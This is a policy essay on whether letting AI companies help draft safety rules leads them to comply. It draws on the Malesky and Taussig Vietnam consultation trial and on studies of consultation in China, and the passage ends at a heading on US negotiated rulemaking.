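# Does involving AI companies in writing safety rules make them comply? Evidence from China, the United States and Europe

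## What participation is supposed to do, and how to tell whether it worked

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence usually let AI companies help write the rules. Companies comment on drafts, send engineers to the committees that write technical standards, negotiate codes of practice, and sign safety pledges at the request of officials. Supporters argue that companies know things about the technology that regulators do not, and that a company will be more willing to follow a rule it helped make. Critics reply that companies use the access to weaken the rules, or to look responsible while changing very little. In this debate, participation means any formal role that regulated firms have in making a rule, from commenting on a draft to writing clauses.

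Passing an audit doesn't show whether helping to write a rule made a company comply with it. Suppose an engineer at a company that trains large language models spends six months on a committee drafting a rule that developers must test each new model, before release, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A year after the rule takes effect, an auditor visits the company, reads its test records and passes it. Several explanations would fit that result. Perhaps the managers came to see the regulator as competent and fair, or the engineer learned what the auditor would look for. The committee may have repaired a requirement that no company could have met, or cut it down to tests the company already ran. The engineer may have become convinced that releasing an untested model is bad engineering. Or perhaps the company would have tested anyway, and sent someone to the committee because it already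 cared about testing.

### Internalization and legitimation

Internalization means keeping to a norm because people in the firm accept it, so that conduct holds when nobody checks and extends to cases the text does not name. The idea comes from social psychology. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looked back on fifty years of work with a model of how people accept influence. In what the model labels compliance, a person goes along to win a reward or avoid a punishment, and the behaviour appears only when the influencing party can observe it. In identification, the person goes along to keep up a relationship or a role, and the behaviour lasts while that role is in mind. In internalization, the behaviour fits the person's own values, and it tends to appear whenever those values bear on the matter, though competing values can still win. (Regulators use "compliance" more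 loosely, for any conduct that meets a rule, whatever the motive. That is the sense that matters for companies.)

Kelman tested the model in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as someone with control over resources, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely in mind, and one with neither. Changes of attitude depended on surveillance among students who heard the speaker with control over resources, but not among those who heard the credible speaker. In a second experiment, published in 1960, some participants heard how a new science programme would serve the value of personal responsibility, while others heard which groups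 were for and against it. Those who heard about personal responsibility carried their new attitudes over to other issues more readily.

In an earlier experiment, seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own views, then wrote essays. Children given strong instructions and offered an attractive reward conformed most in their essays, but those given more freedom changed their private opinions more. This result is more awkward for governments, because the pressure that makes people most obedient may also be the least likely to convince them.

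All of this concerns individuals, but a company is made up of people who can disagree. An engineer can believe in testing before release and still lose the argument to a product manager who has a launch date to meet. Whether a firm internalizes a norm therefore depends on which people accept it and whether they control the budget and the release decision.

Legitimation means making a rule, a regulator or a firm appear rightful, whether or not conduct changes. It comes in two kinds that are easily confused. In one, firms come to see the regulator as rightful. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, take their definition from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people find a legitimate authority "appropriate, proper, and just" and so defer to it out of obligation, without fear of punishment or hope of reward. This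 kind of legitimation may raise compliance by itself, but it falls short of internalization, because a firm that runs safety tests out of deference to the regulator loses its reason to test if the regulator withdraws the rule.

In the other kind, firms gain public standing. A company's name appears on a list of signatories, or its chief executive appears beside a minister, but neither obliges anyone to change how they test a model. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, some industry self-regulation appears to be public relations meant to reduce criticism or the threat of regulation. If it does reduce that threat, it can make conduct worse, because the prospect of stricter law was one reason firms behaved well.

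Firms can gain that standing through symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible signs of compliance (policies, offices, reports) with little effect on what the firm does. Vague laws encourage this. If a statute says only that developers must manage severe risks appropriately, companies will set up risk offices and write procedures, and regulators with no other way to judge compliance may come to treat these as what the law meant. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics work inside AI companies, calls such deference to industry's own standards very likely where AI regulation is too vague.

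Capture happens when regulated firms' influence bends a rule toward their interest and away from the public's. Companies can take part in writing a rule without capturing it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as captured only if its outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced that outcome. The study draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with AI policy experts who did not then work for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or no rules, whereas the older theory of capture describes established companies lobbying for strict rules to keep newcomers out. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured at that point. But the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation between them, which makes it hard to define what is against the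 public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of known capture patterns in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Under the stricter definition, lobbying talk counts as capture only if it changed a policy for the worse, which a count of news reports cannot show.

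### Routes from the committee room to the audit

Malesky and Taussig, who ran a randomized experiment on consulting firms in Vietnam, distinguish three ways participation can work: through legitimacy, through information, and by changing the substance of the rule, which can make the law better or weaker. Research on professions adds a fourth.

Of the ways participation might improve compliance, greater acceptance of the regulator has the most theory behind it. In procedural justice research, Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, trace compliance to a sense of obligation to obey and to trust in the authorities, and warn that regulating by threat can undermine people's own commitment to the rules. They list voice and neutrality in the decision, and trust and respect in the treatment of people, as what makes a procedure feel fair. Participation gives firms a voice, so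 the theory predicts better compliance even from a firm whose suggestions the regulator rejected, provided the hearing was fair. Malesky and Taussig cite a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman that used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if neither does. Players were more likely to follow a cooperative rule after learning that it came from consultation with fellow players. However, a company with a legal department is very different from a player in a laboratory game, and much of the supporting research concerns citizens dealing with police and courts.

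A simpler and often plausible explanation for better compliance is that companies that help write a rule know it better. An engineer on the committee learns what the rule requires and whether the government intends to enforce it. If this knowledge explains the compliance, a company that gets the same briefing without being asked its opinion should comply just as well.

A better-designed rule helps everybody. Regulators lack information about costs and about how products work in practice, and companies can supply it. For example, a company's engineer can point out that a proposed test of a model on its own will miss what the model can do with a web browser and a code interpreter. The improved rule applies to every company, so the one that sent the engineer gains nothing that its rivals don't.

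A weaker rule also raises compliance, because an audit that checks less is easier to pass, but it protects the public less. Firms that did not help write the rule benefit too, with one important exception. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that firms often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices and present them as best practice, knowing that competitors with different systems or fewer resources will struggle to comply. The participants then comply from the first day while the others lag behind. Anyone who looked only at the compliance figures would wrongly conclude that participation had made firms more willing to follow rules.

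Professional norms spread through people. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, an essay first published in 1983, explain that organizations in the same field grow alike because the state and others coerce them, they copy each other, and professions bring shared norms into them. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, formal education and professional networks transmit these norms by spreading a common picture of the state of the art. A standards committee could be such a network. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, recommended using standards to spread a culture of safety and responsibility among AI developers. Cihon hoped standards would do this but had not shown that they did, and in 2019 the leading AI laboratories that shared this hope were mostly absent from the committees. If participation does spread norms this way, its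 effects should follow the engineers who take part. The effects should be strongest in those engineers' own teams, weaken after they resign, and sometimes appear at a rival company that never took part.

The routes make different predictions about firms outside the process, about unwatched conduct, and about situations that the drafters did not foresee.

| Route | Firms that took no part | When nobody checks | Cases the text does not name |
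|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the regulator | Little gain, unless they hear about the consultation and approve | Compliance holds | May extend to the regulator's other rules |
| Knowledge of the rule | Same gain, if someone briefs them | Holds only where the firm was willing anyway | No effect |
| Better-designed rule | Same gain | Improves somewhat, since the rule is easier to follow | No effect |
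| Weaker rule | Same gain, or a loss if the rule copies the participants' habits | Holds, since compliance costs little | No effect |
| Professional norms | Some gain as engineers change jobs | Holds where those engineers have influence | Extends |

### Forms of participation

The forms make a rough ladder, with firms controlling more of the text on each rung.

Commenting on a draft is the lowest level of participation. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, which would be surprising if companies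 were overwhelming regulators with technical material. The study did not examine what agencies did with the evidence, and the earlier research it reviews is divided on that question. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love suspects that agencies cite comments largely to build a record that will hold up in court.

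On a standards committee, engineers write the technical detail themselves. These standards are nominally optional, but law can give them weight. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes standard-setting as a bottom-up process led by industry bodies, and cites Gornet and Maxwell's observation that the presumption makes every other way of showing compliance slower and more expensive. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes most of the country's AI safety standards.

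To write a negotiated rule, the agency brings companies and other affected parties together to agree on a text before it publishes a proposal. Any party that can block consensus has considerable power, although the agency makes the final decision.

In co-regulation, the law sets the duties and firms or other stakeholders help write the detailed terms, which are backed by public enforcement. The main AI example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry participation significantly shaped the EU Code, and the code leaves companies considerable discretion over how to meet their obligations.

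Voluntary commitments, at the top, are published pledges by firms that carry no legal penalty of their own. A firm decides whether to sign and usually has a large say in the wording. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that voluntary governance formalises what willing firms already do, and that the resulting minimum standard binds only those that sign.

The more say a firm has in writing a rule, the harder it is to tell whether participation made it comply. A firm that wrote a clause may feel more bound by it than a firm that sent in a comment, but it also had a better chance to write in what it was already doing. Both effects show up as high compliance.

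### Authoritarian and democratic settings

The labels matter less here than some practical differences, one of which is who besides the companies can object to a weak clause. In a democracy, consumer groups, unions, academics and rival companies can usually object, and journalists can report it, even if the companies have more staff. In a single-party state, officials may be the only people able to object. Participation there can also be limited to a narrower group of firms. Malesky and Taussig report that in Vietnam, large, well-connected firms normally shape policy through informal channels, while business associations struggle to speak for small ones.

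Another difference is whether firms can refuse or sue. Meta publicly declined to sign the EU Code, and American companies can challenge a final federal rule in court. Signing reveals something about a firm that could have refused, even if only that it expected to benefit, but it is almost no evidence that the firm believes in the rules when refusing is dangerous.

How to interpret compliance also depends on what the state can do to a company. Democratic governments can impose heavy fines and withhold contracts, but companies can contest these decisions. An authoritarian government can shut a service down or detain an executive with far fewer checks. High compliance and expressions of support under such conditions may reflect fear. Malesky and Taussig limited their survey question on legitimacy to the competence of business regulators, so that managers would not take it as a question about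 Communist Party rule and answer with false praise. Companies in democracies also respond to state pressure, for example by signing pledges in the hope of heading off a law.

### Five tests

No single observation separates internalization from its imitations. Five together do a fair job.

1. Conduct when unobserved. Does the company run the test on models that no auditor will ever see? This is hard to find out, because the researcher is an observer too. Research on business compliance leans on surveys and government data, as Wu and van Rooij note. The former give the company's own account, and the latter cover what officials happened to inspect. Unannounced inspections, leaked documents and court records get closer.
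2. Compliance that costs money. A company that delays a profitable release because a test went badly has done something that a weakened rule would not have required. A company that publishes a policy document has spent some staff time.
3. Action beyond the text. Suppose the rule covers cyberattacks and the company starts testing, unprompted, for help with biological weapons. Knowledge of the rule cannot explain that. Pressure from customers or insurers might.
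4. Persistence when political pressure fades. Ministers leave office and newspapers lose interest. If the testing stops soon afterwards, the attention was probably holding it up, unless the company replaced the test with a better one.
5. A difference from comparable firms that did not take part. A company can pass all the other tests and owe nothing to participation, because its founders cared about safety before any committee existed.

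Surveillance and conviction can work together, so when applying the first test, good conduct under close watch can still be evidence of a norm. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Norms may therefore be most likely to take hold when regulators watch closely and threaten little.

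The fifth test can also miss an effect of participation. If participation improves or weakens a rule that everyone must follow, participants and outsiders change their behaviour together, and comparing them shows no difference, as Malesky and Taussig point out about their own design. Drafts of the rule therefore have to be compared as well as firms.

### The selection effect

The fifth test, which is the easiest to get wrong, is whether the firms that joined were already more careful than those that didn't. If they were, crediting participation with their good conduct is an error known as the selection effect.

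Suppose there are 100 AI companies, of which 40 are careful and 60 are careless. Nine in ten careful companies test their models before release, compared with two in ten careless ones. A government invites all 100 to help draft a testing rule, and 30 careful companies and 10 careless ones accept. Suppose also that taking part has no effect on any company.

| | Companies | Companies that test | Share |
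|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, took part | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Careless, took part | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All participants | 40 | 29 | 73% |
| Careful, stayed away | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Careless, stayed away | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All non-participants | 60 | 19 | 32% |

Participants test at more than twice the rate of non-participants, a gap of about 41 percentage points, but participation caused none of it. Among careful companies, participants and non-participants test at the same rate, and the same is true among careless companies. Carefulness can't be observed directly, so researchers usually use past conduct as a stand-in. This is sensible because Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments.

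Comparing the same companies before and after a consultation can also mislead. Suppose that, a year later, a scandal frightens the careless companies, and four in ten of them now test. The number of participants that test rises from 29 to 31, and a government could credit its consultation with the gain. Among non-participants, the number rises from 19 to 29. Comparing the two increases, 5 percentage points against 17, would even suggest that participation did harm, although it still had no effect. This is because the scandal led careless companies to start testing, and most of those had not participated.

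Drawing lots to decide which companies the government consults solves this problem, because careful and careless companies then fall into both groups in about equal proportion, and later shocks hit both groups alike. This requires many firms and a government willing to leave some out. Neither condition holds in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable models and governments want to consult all of them. A draw was possible in Vietnam, which had hundreds of small firms handling hazardous chemicals.

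## Consulting firms in single-party states: the Vietnam experiment and evidence from China

Since 2008, Vietnamese law has required ministries to post draft regulations for at least 60 days of public comment, but they often fail to do so. A 2012 report by the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, cited by Malesky and Taussig, found that 13 ministries and the central bank had posted only 39% of their legal documents online. Small firms often learned of a new rule when it took effect, or when an inspector arrived to enforce it. Because ministries consulted hardly any small firms, researchers could run an experiment in which they chose some at random and consulted them, without taking anything away from the rest.

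### The trial

The labour ministry was drafting the rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. It covered how to store chemicals that react with each other, where to put washing basins, and how close to a storehouse anyone may weld, among other things. Malesky and Taussig worked with the chamber, a business association partly funded by the central government and led by Communist Party members. The chamber passed firms' comments on to the drafting committee.

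The researchers started from a tax list of 18,701 firms in and around Hanoi, most of which were inactive or unrelated to chemicals. That left 2,635 firms, of which 1,200 agreed to take part. Because these firms volunteered, they may not be typical. But the researchers assigned them to groups at random only after they had agreed, so willingness to take part can't explain any difference between the groups.

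Between October 2014 and January 2015, teams visited all 1,200 firms and asked to see the chief executive, whom they met at 64% of firms. The 388 firms in the placebo group watched a seven-minute video about the chamber's efforts to gather business views on regulation. The 295 firms in the information group received the draft rule with a summary of 11 clauses likely to cost them money or require effort, and watched a video explaining those clauses. The 517 firms in the consultation group received the same materials and video as the information group, then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it. A few months later, they also received a report by post on how the drafting committee had responded.

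About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety auditor, who would advise on the cheapest way to comply. The researchers told the auditors nothing about their hypotheses or the three groups. This second round included 830 firms. Each group had lost about 30% of its firms, so dropouts are unlikely to have biased the comparison.

| Group | First visit | Second visit | Had heard of the draft | Let the auditor in | Compliance, counting refusals as zero | Compliance where the auditor got in |
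|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 388 | 265 | 20% | 60% | 36% | about 60% |
| Information only | 295 | 205 | 45% | 58% | 35% | about 60% |
| Consultation | 517 | 360 | 58% | 66% | 40% | about 60% |

The researchers first examined managers' opinions of the regulator. In both rounds, they asked managers whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% among consulted firms, and from 52.4% to 69.2% among the rest. The increase was 6.8 percentage points larger among consulted firms, although 2.6 of those points reflect their lower start. Most of the increase was common to all groups, perhaps because the chamber had made friendly visits to every firm.

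The second outcome was whether firms let the auditor see the factory floor. All 830 firms met the auditor and answered the survey, but 38% then refused to show the floor. Many managers apparently doubted the promise that nothing the auditor saw would reach the government. After adjusting for size, sector and location, Malesky and Taussig found that consulted firms were 9.3 percentage points more likely to allow access.

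The third outcome was compliance with the rule itself. The auditors scored firms on ten clauses, because the committee had dropped the eleventh from the final text. Each firm's compliance is the share of relevant clauses that it met. The average was about 36%, and consulted firms scored 5.5 percentage points higher.

Both leads are smaller when consulted firms are compared with the placebo group, which received nothing. The statistical model measures what consultation adds to information, so the 9.3 and 5.5 points are leads over the information group, which did slightly worse than the placebo group. The article presents the 9.3 points as a lead over the placebo group, as does *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. In their appendix, Malesky and Taussig compare consulted firms with the placebo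 group directly and find leads of 7.6 points on access and 3.8 on compliance. When they adjust for which auditor made the visit, the compliance lead falls to 2.7 points, which could be chance.

### Acceptance, knowledge or an easier rule

Information alone had no detectable effect. Firms that saw the draft and the video were slightly less likely than placebo firms to let the auditor in, and they complied slightly less, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that participation works simply by telling firms what a rule requires.

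The invitation to comment seems to have mattered more than any influence over the text, and consulted firms' higher compliance did not come from winning concessions that suited them. Chemical safety experts judged that 72% of the consulted firms had offered nothing clear enough for the committee to use. When Malesky and Taussig dropped the other 28%, along with similar firms from the other two groups, the effect on compliance grew to between 6.4 and 13.1 points, depending on the adjustments, though in a sample of only 330 firms. Firms that offered usable comments were 7 to 12 points less likely to open their doors than other consulted firms, but firms chose whether to comment, so this comparison isn't randomized.

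Malesky and Taussig conclude that consultation worked by making managers see the regulator as more legitimate, as procedural justice research predicts. Two findings make this explanation less certain.

The consulted firms also knew the rule better, which could explain some of the difference in compliance. A year later, 58% of them had heard of the draft, compared with 45% of the information group, and they rated their own understanding of it higher. Managers think more carefully about a clause when they have to say what it would cost than when they watch a video. To deal with part of this problem, the researchers also mailed the committee's responses to 97 randomly chosen firms in the information group. Consulted firms still complied 6.8 points more than those 97. But reading a report takes less thought than answering questions about one's own factory, and Malesky and Taussig leave open the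 possibility that participation worked through active learning or by making managers expect stricter enforcement.

The other finding is in the appendix and gets little attention. The auditors checked four more requirements: two from parts of the same regulation that the researchers had not shown to any firm, and two from a fire safety rule written by a different agency. Malesky and Taussig found no sign that consulted firms did better on these. The firms should have done better on at least the labour ministry's other two clauses if consultation had made managers defer to the ministry in general, and on all four requirements if it had made them care more about safety. Checking only four requirements could miss a small effect, but this is the closest the trial comes to testing internalization.

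### How solid is the compliance result?

Malesky and Taussig counted every firm that refused an audit as complying with nothing, and the compliance result depends heavily on this. Dividing each group's compliance by its rate of access gives the average compliance among firms that let auditors in. This is about 60% in all three groups, as the last column of the table shows, so the difference in overall compliance comes almost entirely from how many firms agreed to an audit.

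Consultation may still have improved safety. It may have persuaded some less compliant firms to let the auditor in, and these firms would have lowered their group's average and hidden any improvement. Whether safety did improve depends on conditions in the factories that no auditor saw.

To test the assumption, Malesky and Taussig recalculated the effect many times, each time supposing that the refusing firms complied a little more. The effect stays statistically significant until their supposed compliance reaches 32%, about half the level in the audited firms, and stays positive until 60%. A second method, Lee bounds, estimates that consultation raised compliance by 7.8 points if the refusing firms complied little and lowered it by 5.9 points if they complied a lot, though the latter figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

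Some evidence suggests that the refusing firms were worse. Only 9% of them rated the regulation highly, compared with 18% of the firms that let the auditor in, and they were more likely to say that officials use regulations to extract bribes (50% against 43%). But a manager who expects officials to demand bribes has good reason to keep out a state-linked auditor even if the factory is safe. A cleaner check uses only the districts where auditors got into more than 80% of factories. It gives an estimate of about 6 points, close to the main one, but with 207 firms this could easily be due to chance.

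Even under the main assumption, consulted firms did clearly better on only two of the ten clauses, washing facilities and lightning protection, after the researchers corrected for testing all ten at once.

The access result is more reliable because it is based on what firms did and doesn't depend on guesses about closed factories. However, Malesky and Taussig did not list access as an outcome in the plan they registered before the trial, an omission they disclose. Researchers register such plans so that they can't pick out favourable results afterwards. The legitimacy result is the weakest because it rests on a single question that managers answered to representatives of a state-linked body, and it is significant only at the 10% level under a simpler statistical model.

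### Which firms responded

The gains came from firms with 10 to 200 employees, among which Malesky and Taussig estimate that consultation raised access by 11.9 points and compliance by 8.0. It made no clear difference to smaller firms. Among firms with more than 200 employees, the consulted ones complied less than the others, by about 51 points in the main estimate and 33 after adjusting for the auditor. These large and unstable estimates probably come from a handful of firms, since only 18% of the firms in the second round had more than 50 employees. The trial doesn't suggest that consultation improves large companies' behavior, and the evidence is too weak to conclude that it worsens it.

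Part of the reason may be that large firms had less to gain. In the placebo group they already complied far more than small ones, and inspectors are more likely to visit them. They also had less need to be invited to comment. In a 2016 survey that Malesky and Taussig cite, 61% of private Vietnamese firms said the state was biased in favour of large, elite private companies. A workshop with 30 employees was not used to the chamber visiting to ask its opinion of a draft.

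### How the firms' comments changed the rule

The trial could not show whether consultation had made the rule better or weaker. Malesky and Taussig (2019) examined that question for the same regulation in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*.

The ministry bureau responsible for the first draft had seven full-time employees and three interns, and nobody on the drafting committee was a chemist. The committee downloaded foreign regulations and visited two large companies, one state-owned and one multinational. It then turned most of the state-owned company's internal safety standards into the draft. That company used only chemicals whose fires can be put out with water, so the draft called for water-based extinguishers everywhere. Water does not put out some chemical fires, and a firm that kept the right extinguisher for them would have broken the rule. The committee noticed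 the mistake only after several firms pointed it out.

Other changes weakened the rule. The first draft banned welding within 20 metres of a chemical storehouse. One consulted firm asked for a shorter distance where a wall separated the welding from the storehouse. The committee cut the distance to 15 metres for everyone, whether or not there was a wall.

Independent safety experts assessed 14 revised clauses for the 2019 study. The study attributes eight of the revisions to firms' comments, and the assessors judged that three of these made workers less safe, two made them safer and three made no difference. The committee made the other six revisions on experts' advice, and one of these made workers less safe while two made them safer. This looks like mild evidence that firms weakened the rule, but the result depends on which changes are attributed to them. The appendix to the trial traces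 only three changes to firms' comments, and attributes the rest, including the cut in the welding distance, to the committee itself or to other government experts. Of those three changes, two made workers safer and none made them less safe. Even with a short regulation and full access to the comments, it is hard to tell who was responsible for each change.

The main part of the study was an online survey experiment with 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, none of whose firms had taken part in the consultation. The managers compared the old and new versions of the 14 clauses without knowing which was which or whose advice had shaped each clause. They chose the revised version about 60% of the time when it came from firms and 39% when it came from experts. The gap was widest for clauses where the safety experts saw no difference in protection, which suggests that firms had mostly made the wording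 clearer or more practical.

The researchers also asked half of the managers to pick the version that was better for business, and the other half to pick the one that protected employees better. The preference for peers' changes was stronger among managers thinking about employees (24 points against 17), though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. We would expect the opposite if firms liked these changes because they weakened the rule. With just 14 clauses, each on a different subject, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the overall pattern.

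In a separate part of the experiment, Malesky and Taussig told some managers that the revisions came from over 400 small and medium-sized firms, and told others that they came from safety experts. The source made no difference to which clauses the managers preferred. But only 6% of those who heard about the firms agreed that officials use regulations to extract bribes, compared with 25% of those who heard about the experts. Only 72 of the 121 managers gave a definite answer to this question. Malesky and Taussig estimated the other answers from the firms' characteristics, and the result held without these estimates. Hearing that the state had consulted other firms improved its reputation, even among managers who thought no better of the rule. The study did not measure whether this legitimation led to compliance.

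### When nobody answers the comments

Another paper by the same researchers, *The danger of not listening to firms* (Malesky and Taussig, 2017), suggests that consulting firms and then ignoring what they say would backfire. It studied a representative sample of Vietnamese firms, most of them small or medium-sized. Firms that had participated in designing a regulation were more likely to comply with it, but only if they saw the government as responsive to their input. Participants that did not see it as responsive were less likely to comply than firms that had never participated. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because it relies on how firms viewed the government. A manager who already distrusts officials may both see them as unresponsive and ignore their rules.

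Malesky and Taussig also planned to randomize the government's responses in the trial, but gave this up because too few firms made comments worth answering. The trial therefore shows what happened after a single consultation that gave most firms little reason to be disappointed. Malesky and Taussig ask how long firms will keep believing they have a voice if officials consult them only for show.

### Consultation in China

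China also puts draft laws and regulations out for public comment, and on a much larger scale. The National People's Congress (the national legislature) and the ministries run websites where people can submit comments. According to the Wilson Center (2024), these are short typed reactions from individuals, visible only to the officials who receive them. A large number of comments may catch officials' attention, but other ways of influencing policy are more effective. Because the public can't see the comments, outsiders can't check whether officials answered an objection or even how many people raised it.

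*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* recounts that about 100,000 people sent in more than 120,000 comments on a Chinese draft law that would have penalized "harming national sentiments", which was open for comment for 30 days in September 2023. Meanwhile, videos supporting the draft flooded Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many were apparently independent but used strikingly similar wording. The state, or people sympathetic to it, can try to influence public opinion while officials are collecting it.

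*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) argues that even a government that faces no competitive elections has reasons to ask for comments, because a complex market economy is too hard to govern by command alone. Officials need information about local problems, and they need people to go along with decisions. They can get both by letting people argue about a policy while keeping the final decision for themselves. The paper calls this authoritarian deliberation, where deliberation means influencing someone by giving reasons, without threats or payment. In the paper's view, this might either make one-party rule more stable or lead gradually towards democracy.

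Six years later, the evidence favoured stability. He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, counted the official documents about public hearings in a Chinese legal database. The number rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then settled at around 1,500 a year, even as political controls tightened under Xi Jinping. He also visited cities that were trying out new forms of consultation. In Haining, people with a grievance against the government could choose a jury to consider it from a pool of 100 citizens, deputies, lawyers, mediators and others. Over ten years, the topics had become more substantial and now included land seizures and compensation. But the party still decided which subjects people could discuss and at what level of government, and it steered discussion away from unapproved topics. This research describes consultation well, but a count of documents can't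 show whether anyone's conduct changed.

Consultation may still influence policy within those limits. A review of this research in La Vie des idées (2026), a French journal of ideas, credits Rory Truex with showing that consultation at the National People's Congress measurably affects policy. It also credits Yoel Kornreich with showing that people who care about a particular issue use online platforms to influence administrative decisions, to a limited but real extent.

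The effect of consultation on opinion depends on who is consulted. In a survey experiment, Truex (2017), *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, showed the Chinese legislature's new online participation portals to randomly chosen internet users. Those who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and found it more responsive than those who did not, but only among less educated people with little access to politics. The Vietnamese trial has a similar pattern, with gains among modest-sized firms, which were not used to having a say, and none among large ones.

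Using such a portal may have the opposite effect from learning that it exists. In *Participation Disenchants*, Bogs found evidence in survey data and online fieldwork from China that people felt less able to influence politics online after first trying to. This fits the 2017 finding about Vietnamese firms, since people who have sent a comment can notice that nothing happened.

Results like these rely on what people tell researchers, and people in a repressive state may hide their views. List experiments are one way to address this. Each respondent says how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the average totals shows what share of people agree with it. Using this method, *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* estimates support for the Communist Party at between 50%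 and 70%, and treats even this as an upper bound because respondents may still fear surveillance. Random assignment, as in Truex's study, removes a constant level of false praise from the comparison, but it does not help if seeing an official website makes people more careful about what they say.

Few of these studies concern compliance, and fewer still concern firms. The largest experiment, *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China*, concerns neither. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2024) randomly chose communities whose residents would help decide local budgets, in an intervention reaching over 20 million people. They studied civic engagement and government accountability, and the residents had no rule to obey. Stromseth, Malesky and Gueorguiev's 2017 book *China's Governance Puzzle* is more relevant to compliance. They compared Chinese provinces over time and argued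 that greater transparency and participation, with help from active media and civil society, had reduced corruption and improved compliance with the law. But the reforms were not randomly assigned, and a well-run province may both consult more and enforce its laws better. Malesky and Taussig count the book among early studies with mixed results on what happens when governments respond little to comments over time.

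How firms are consulted matters too. In Vietnam, a chamber representative visited the factory, usually met the chief executive, and went through the draft clause by clause. Malesky and Taussig concede that no government could afford to do this for every firm and every rule. Online comment is cheap, but in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, Taussig and Malesky doubt that the effect on compliance would survive moving the whole process online.

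### From small factories to large AI companies

A company that builds advanced AI models is very unlike the firms that responded in Vietnam. It probably has staff who meet officials regularly, so it learns nothing new from an invitation to comment about whether the regulator respects it. The route to compliance that Malesky and Taussig favour would therefore have little effect. On their evidence, a government seeking more compliance through consultation would do better to consult the small developers it normally ignores.

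Large AI companies also have much more to contribute than the firms in the Vietnam experiment. Most of those firms offered nothing the committee could use, so the researchers could largely set aside changes to the rule as an explanation. When companies send engineers and lawyers to draft clauses, the most likely explanation for any rise in compliance is that the rule changed. In that case, how the first draft was written is a better guide than the experiment. A small bureau without its own experts visited two big companies and copied the practices of one, and the error came to light only when a wide range of other firms commented. An AI regulator that talks to a few leading developers could make the same kind of mistake, and would need to hear from smaller developers and businesses that use the models to discover it.

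The Vietnam experiment also dealt with a hazard that threatens the firm itself. A chemical fire destroys the firm's stock and may kill its owner, who in a small Vietnamese firm usually works on the site. Malesky and Taussig therefore doubt that their result extends to environmental or food safety rules, where other people suffer most of the harm. Much of the risk from AI also falls on other people. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer's reputation may suffer and it may perhaps lose a lawsuit, but its staff are in no danger.

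The manager who answered the chamber's questions could also move the chemicals on the factory floor, but in a large AI company, the person who attends the consultation may work in a policy department and have no say over how engineers test a model.

The finding about access may be more useful. Regulators and outside testers often need a company's permission to examine a model or its test records, much as the auditors needed permission to enter a factory. Consultation might make companies more willing to grant it, although the results for large firms in Vietnam don't support this. Greater access would not necessarily mean greater safety, since the auditors found about the same level of compliance in every group once they were inside.

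The warning about unanswered comments probably applies more strongly to AI companies. A company that submitted 40 pages of amendments will compare them with the final text line by line, whereas a small workshop that ticked boxes on a tablet may never find out what happened to its answers.

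## Negotiated rules and industry self-regulation in the United States: environment, chemicals and nuclear power

An American company that dislikes a new safety rule can sue, whereas a Vietnamese workshop can do little except ignore it. By the 1980s many officials believed that companies and campaigners sued over most regulations issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the figure they usually gave was 80%. Reformers hoped that the two sides would sue less and comply more if they wrote the rules together. The chemical and nuclear industries went further and set up their own safety programmes.

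### Drafting a rule by consensus

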